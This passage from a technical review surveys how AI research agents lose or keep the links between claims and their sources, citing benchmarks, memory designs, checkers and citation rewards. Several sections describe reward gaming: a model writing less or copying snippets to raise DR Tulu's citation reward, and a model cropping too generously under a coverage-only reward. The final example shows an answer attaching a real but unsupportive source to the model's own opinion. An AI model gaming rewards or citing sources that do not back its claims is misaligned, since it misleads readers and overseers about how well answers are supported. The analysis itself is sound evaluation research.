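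We can learn little about RAG from the fabrication rates, because the tested models had to produce titles, authors and identifiers largely from memory, whereas a RAG system supplies an identifier with each passage. Stability is more relevant when a user asks for a rewrite and the system doesn't search again. The model then has to copy references from its earlier replies. The tested models could have done the same, because the whole conversation stayed in their context.

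### Citation scores from one reply to the next

No published study seems to track both citation recall and precision at every turn of a long conversation. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 benchmarks, one of chatbot conversations and one of revised research reports.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations where another model played the user and asked follow-up questions. The models were told to cite sources in every reply. For questions on law, research and medicine, a judge looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where necessary. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source did not support it. Across these subjects and a separate set of coding questions, the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a failure rate of about 30%.

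Fan and colleagues report that failures become more common in later turns, and attribute this to early errors carrying over. But follow-up questions may also ask for finer details than the opening question, which would make later claims harder to support. The score resembles citation precision, since it covers only claims that come with a reference.

Revising a report gives a cleaner comparison because the research question stays the same. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had research agents write a report and then revise it after one of three requests: to reflect on and improve it, to add or correct specific content, or to change its format. They measured citation correctness, the share of cited claims that the sources supported, though they call it "citation faithfulness".

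The table shows the average across three sets of questions, with changes in percentage points.

| Agent | First report | After reflecting | After a content request | After a format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 69.1% | −6.6 | −14.5 | −14.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 74.5% | −61.3 | −19.5 | −33.8 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 76.4% | −5.5 | −6.9 | −3.6 |
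| DR Tulu | 69.0% | −4.1 | −4.8 | −2.3 |

Within individual sets of questions, citation accuracy fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. The share of all claims with a supporting citation, which is closer to recall, fell in 33 of 36. Harder material is unlikely to explain the drops after format requests, because a request for bullet points or a short summary shouldn't require any new claims.

One possible explanation is that agents rewrite claims without their sources in view. In the study's formal description, an agent receives the question, its earlier reports and the user's feedback, but not the pages behind the first report. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) adds that current research agents have no built-in way to revise a report over several turns. Perplexity's drop of 61 points after reflecting is so much larger than the others that it may have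 a separate cause, such as a fault in how the system handles links in follow-ups.

These citation results cover a single revision, so they can't show whether accuracy keeps falling or levels off.

Keeping less of the conversation might help. *CORAL* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used ALCE's rules to score citations in conversations built from Wikipedia pages, combining the results from all turns. It tested six small models with either the whole conversation or a summary of it, and the summary raised both recall and precision for five of them. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the task gained the most, with recall rising from 6.6% to 14.1% and precision from 16.8% to 31.1%.

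Cheng and colleagues suggest that the summary filtered out noise. But their method also condensed the retrieved passages, so the shorter conversation may not have caused all of the improvement. Even the best of these models left most of its sentences without adequate support, so the result may not apply to current systems that cite much more accurately.

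## Methods that keep claims tied to their sources

Agents lose track of sources when they revise a report without access to the original pages, or when they write from notes that no longer show where each fact came from. Developers can counter this by changing the memory an agent keeps as it searches, changing how it adds citations, checking the finished draft, or training the model to preserve sources. Few papers on these methods report citation scores, and even fewer isolate the effect of the component meant to preserve sources.

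### Memory that stores facts with their sources

ReTree, a memory system from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory*, separates what the agent reads at each step from what the software stores. A search goes like this:

1. The agent reads the question, a summary of at most 140 words, and the five stored facts whose wording is closest to the question and summary. It then writes a query or stops.
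2. The search engine returns up to five passages.
3. A language model extracts at most six facts and gives the number of the passage that each one came from. Software looks up the web address, so the model never has to copy one.
4. Software stores each fact with its address and a permanent identifier. The facts go into a new node of a tree, below the node for the previous step, along with an updated summary.
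5. When the search ends, the model breaks its answer into claims and gives each one the identifiers of the facts behind it. Software can then follow an identifier to the fact, the address and the saved text of the passage.

The model rewrites the summary at every step but does not change the facts. Under the simple assumption in the section on handovers, the link between a claim and its source survives k rewrites with probability p^k. Here k stays at about two however long the search runs, because the only rewrites are from passage to fact and from fact to answer.

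The software uses the tree to make corrections. In the paper's example, the agent first reads that Alice is a company's chief executive, then finds Alice's birthplace. A later page names Bob as chief executive instead. One model call checks whether the two facts conflict, and a second confirms that they do. The software then replaces the fact and its source at the node where Alice first appeared and deletes every node below it, including the one with Alice's birthplace. This can also delete facts that were still correct.

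Yang and colleagues measured citations on 600 questions from FRAMES, which each take several documents to answer. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used the same search engine, and could search at most eight times. A claim counted towards recall if at least one of its cited passages supported it by itself.

| What the agent works from | Citation precision | Citation recall | Claims with no citation |
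|---|---|---|---|
| ReTree | 44.5% | 41.3% | 14.8% |
| The full record of the search | 37.7% | 27.1% | 33.1% |
| One running report and a list of addresses | 16.8% | 21.4% | 5.9% |

The running report is the most informative row. That agent folded each new result into a single text of at most 200 words and kept the addresses in a separate, unordered list, so the addresses had to be matched to claims afterwards. Nearly every claim had a citation, but five out of six citations were wrong. The model and questions were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that rewriting can break the link between a claim and its source, even in a short search.

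It is less clear how much the tree itself contributes. Yang and colleagues also built a version that stores the same facts and sources in a flat list, but they left it out of the citation test because it stores sources in the same way. ReTree went back to correct an earlier fact in only 9.6% to 17.5% of runs, depending on the dataset, so storing each fact with its source probably explains most of the gain. In that case, a flat list would give most of the benefit with less computation, since the tree needed 7% to 11% more model calls and 10% to 13% more tokens. However, the tree's answers were 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the list's across four datasets.

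The test also used short search records. On FRAMES, the full record averaged only 1,920 characters at its longest, or roughly 300 words. A deep research agent may hold hundreds of times as much text.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system designed for long conversations rather than web search. It keeps both summaries and originals, saving the conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens and labeling each summary with the identifiers of the pages it summarizes. When a question arrives, a small model called a router reads the relevant summaries and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages. For example, if a summary has reduced a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences" and the user asks whether a snack is safe, the system has to open the linked page to find the allergy.

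On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, accuracy was 0.755 with summaries alone, 0.851 with TierMem and 0.873 when the system always read the original pages. Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem used 54.1% fewer input tokens than always reading the originals, but the reduction is about 46% after counting the 584 tokens per question that the router reads. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval, TierMem's accuracy fell further below that of always reading the originals (0.752 against 0.808).

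Zhu and colleagues did test the links separately. Without them, the system had to search all the saved pages whenever the summaries fell short, and its accuracy on those questions was 77.5%, compared with 81.7% with the links. Keeping track of sources can therefore help an agent answer correctly as well as cite those sources, although this study scored only the answers.

*ClueFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to train the agent. The agent writes down evidence and candidate answers as it searches. Software then matches each useful piece of evidence to the search action that supplied it, by comparing addresses, titles and wording. Training gives a little extra credit to the turns that found the evidence, recorded it and submitted the answer.

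On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent trained only on whether its answers were correct reached 55.7% accuracy, and one trained with the extra credit reached 59.8%. Accuracy was 54.3% when all the extra credit went to the turns that found evidence and none to the turns that recorded it. ClueFlow's agents could make up to 800 browsing calls per question, compared with ReTree's eight searches. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not citation scores, so ReTree is the only one of these three designs with direct evidence that it improves citations.

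### Citing during or after writing

Designers must still choose whether a model with a good memory should cite sources as it writes or add citations to a finished draft. Saxena and colleagues compared these approaches using four methods of each kind. All but one of the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B.

They scored citations against lists of correct sources. Coverage is the share of those sources that appear in the answer. Their "citation correctness" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall against the list, so it is labeled F1 in the table.

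| Dataset | During writing: coverage | During writing: F1 | After writing: coverage | After writing: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off: citing after writing covers more sources but is less precise than citing during writing. Only FEVER shows this trade-off in these figures. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored twice as high on both measures, and on the other two datasets the F1 scores were almost equal.

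The FEVER result is also hard to interpret because the paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same way. If recall had been 27%, like coverage, F1 could not have exceeded 43%. The reported F1 of 94% must have been calculated some other way, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

The methods also differed in how they gather and check evidence. On ALCE, the stronger method for citing after writing searches repeatedly for evidence and verifies the citations it attaches, while the method it was compared with retrieves evidence and reasons step by step as it writes. The extra searching and checking may have mattered more than when the citations were added. Retrieval had a large effect on FEVER, where adding it to a model that cites while writing raised F1 from 27% to 77%.

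Two annotators from a university library also checked 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. Every claim had adequate support in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those with citations written along with the text. Fabricated citations, or citations to sources outside the correct list, were common in both groups (37% and 41%).

Citing afterwards is attractive for an agent that has run many searches, because the second pass can repair links between claims and sources that the notes have lost, but it needs the retrieved text to do so. The agent with the running report had kept little more than a list of addresses, and its citation precision was 16.8%. Even with the full text, better scores would not mean that the citations were more faithful.

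### Checking the finished draft

Some systems give the second pass to a separate agent. Anthropic's research system, for instance, has a subagent that handles only citations. Such an agent can look for a better source, delete the citation, or change the claim to match the source.

Deleting a bad citation raises precision but leaves the claim without a source, as happened with the link-repair step in the legal AI system L-MARS. Finding a better source can raise both precision and recall, but it requires another search. Weakening the claim can also raise both, but it gives the reader less information.

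The checker's own mistakes matter too. Let a be the share of citations that are correct, r the share of correct citations that the checker wrongly rejects, and f the share of incorrect ones that it wrongly accepts. If the system deletes everything the checker rejects, then:

precision after checking = a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f)

Suppose 60% of the citations are correct, and the checker wrongly rejects 18% of the correct ones (r = 0.18, the lowest rate among the eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested) and accepts 10% of the incorrect ones (f = 0.10). Deleting the rejected citations raises precision from 60% to about 92%. But it also removes correct citations, so if every claim had exactly one citation, recall would fall from 60% to 49%.

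This kind of checker therefore suits readers who would rather have no citation than a wrong one. For other readers, it would be better to flag the rejected citations and search again.

### Rewarding good citations in training

Developers can also train the model to cite well in the first place. Shao and colleagues did this for DR Tulu with reinforcement learning, in which a citation score formed part of the reward. The score starts by splitting the answer into claims. For each claim c, a judge model supplies two numbers:

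- **Recall, r(c).** This is 1 if the cited snippets together fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not. A claim with no citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one.
- **Precision, p(c).** This is 1 if the cited snippets together are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim with no citation gets 1.

The two combine into an F1 score for the claim, which is 0 when both are 0:

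f(c) = 2 × r(c) × p(c) / (r(c) + p(c))

The reward also depends on whether the identifiers are real. V is the share of the different identifiers in the answer that match a snippet the agent retrieved, or 0 if the answer has no citations. The full citation reward is:

reward = 0.6 × (average of f(c) over all claims) + 0.4 × V

The answer about George Harrison in the worked example has five sentences, each treated as one claim. The first three are fully supported and each score 1. The fourth cites a list of albums for the claim that Harrison produced films, and the fifth gives a date of death with no citation, so both score 0. The average is 0.6. All five identifiers are real, so V is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76.

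The formula penalises some errors weakly or not at all. V detects invented identifiers but not real identifiers attached to the wrong claim, the error that long searches are thought to cause. An answer whose citations all pointed to real but useless snippets would still receive 0.4. The third Harrison sentence also cites a history of the electric guitar that adds no support. ALCE penalises that citation, but this reward does not, because the judge assesses all the snippets for a claim together. Dropping the last two sentences would raise the reward from 0.76 to 1, so a model could still gain by writing less.

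Copying a snippet word for word also earns perfect recall and precision scores, much as it did under ALCE's rules. A model trained on this reward alone could learn to paste together extracts that don't answer the question.

Shao and colleagues rely on another part of the reward to prevent this. The model answers each question eight times, and a second model compares the answers and writes new grading criteria. Some criteria deduct points for bad habits, and the paper names copying as one they could suppress. In a demonstration, such criteria reduced a different habit, including irrelevant Python code in answers. The paper gives no figures for copying.

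DR Tulu's citations improved a great deal over its full training, as the table shows for a benchmark of scientific literature questions. GPT-4.1-mini provided the reward during training, but Gemini 2.5 Flash judged these results, so the gain does not depend on a single model's grading.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
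| DR Tulu after learning from example searches | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 92.4% | 81.2% |

Ai2 ScholarQA, which had the best citations, gathers all its sources before it starts writing. DR Tulu made an average of 4.3 tool calls on the same questions. This fits the argument that citations get worse over long searches, but ScholarQA also has a more powerful model and a fixed procedure built for scientific questions, so the number of searches may have had no effect.

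It is uncertain how much of DR Tulu's gain came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 training steps because the reward had stopped improving and the calls to the judge greatly slowed training. They also continued training from that point to step 1,300 both with and without the reward. Average scores over four benchmarks were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without.

They do not give separate citation scores for this test, but the overall score on the scientific benchmark is the average of four measures, two of which are citation precision and recall. The two versions scored 86.4 and 86.7, so citations can't have become much worse without the reward unless the other two measures rose enough to offset the drop.

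However, citation performance dropped later in the main training run, and the team switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. A model that has learned to cite well apparently keeps the skill for a while, then loses some of it when other goals dominate. Both versions in the test had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the test can't show how a model trained without it from the start would have performed.

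A method that takes fewer resources is to train a model on its own well-cited answers. Shao and colleagues tried this, keeping answers that scored above 0.6 on both citation precision and their grading criteria. The training helped slightly at first, but after reinforcement learning the model did worse on two benchmarks than a model that had skipped this step.

### Rewarding citations of the right size

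Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more complete test of a citation reward in *MCite-RL*, though on a different kind of citation. To answer a question, their agent retrieves an image of a document page, crops it one or more times to narrow down the area, then gives an answer and cites its evidence by drawing a box around it.

Training rewarded two things about citations. The coverage reward is the share of the correct region that remains in the final crop. The overlap reward compares the final box with the correct one:

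overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

A box that contains all the evidence but is twice as large as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that captures half the evidence and nothing else. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about Wikipedia pages.

| Training | Correct answers | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.04% |
| Example searches only | 45.8% | 18.66% |
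| Reinforcement learning, no citation reward | 54.2% | 20.56% |
| With the coverage reward only | 54.0% | 13.15% |
| With the overlap reward only | 57.6% | 34.50% |
| With both citation rewards | 60.0% | 36.05% |

Searching and cropping in several steps did not produce good citations without training. GPT-4o reached an overlap of only 3.40% with this procedure. For the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary one-pass retrieval did slightly better than the untrained procedure (1.62%), which also produced far fewer correct answers (9.6% compared with 40.8%). The untrained model apparently could not carry out the steps, so its score is weak evidence about whether repeated searching harms citations.

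The effect of the citation rewards is much clearer, because the rest of the training stayed the same. Together they raised overlap by about 15 percentage points and correct answers by about 6. When Zhao and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers, overlap rose further, to 41.65%, but correct answers fell to 53.2%.

The coverage reward made citations worse when used without the overlap reward. A large crop is the safest way to keep all the evidence, so the model learned to crop too generously. The same would probably happen with text, because a model rewarded only for including the evidence has an incentive to cite whole pages. Penalizing unnecessary text encourages the model to cite only the sentence or two that matter.

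### When the link works but the source does not support the claim

All of these methods make it easier to trace a claim to a source, but the source may still not support the claim. In ReTree, software can follow every valid identifier to a saved passage, yet more than half of the cited passages failed to support their claims. A judge found that only 44.8% of the regions that MCite-RL's best model cited on Wikipedia pages gave direct and sufficient support for the answer.

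One of DR Tulu's published answers, on how a particular variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease, shows how this can happen. Near the end, the answer recommends laboratory experiments and says that catalogues of variants "emphasize the need for functional characterization", meaning tests of what a variant does in cells. It cites a search result titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6".

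The identifier is real, and the source is about the right kind of variants. A list of variants might well confirm that a given variant is on record, and the answer cites the same result for that earlier. But such a list is much less likely to advise scientists on which experiments to run. The paper prints only the titles of the cited results, so the snippet could contain such advice, but the sentence reads more like the model's own opinion with a convenient source attached.

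DR Tulu's reward would give this citation full credit for its identifier, and probably for relevance too. Only the recall judgment could catch the problem, and whether it does depends on how strict the judge is and how much of the source it can read. Under the paper's instructions for checking cited claims against web pages, a judge that can see only a title should accept the claim if the title suggests that the source is relevant.
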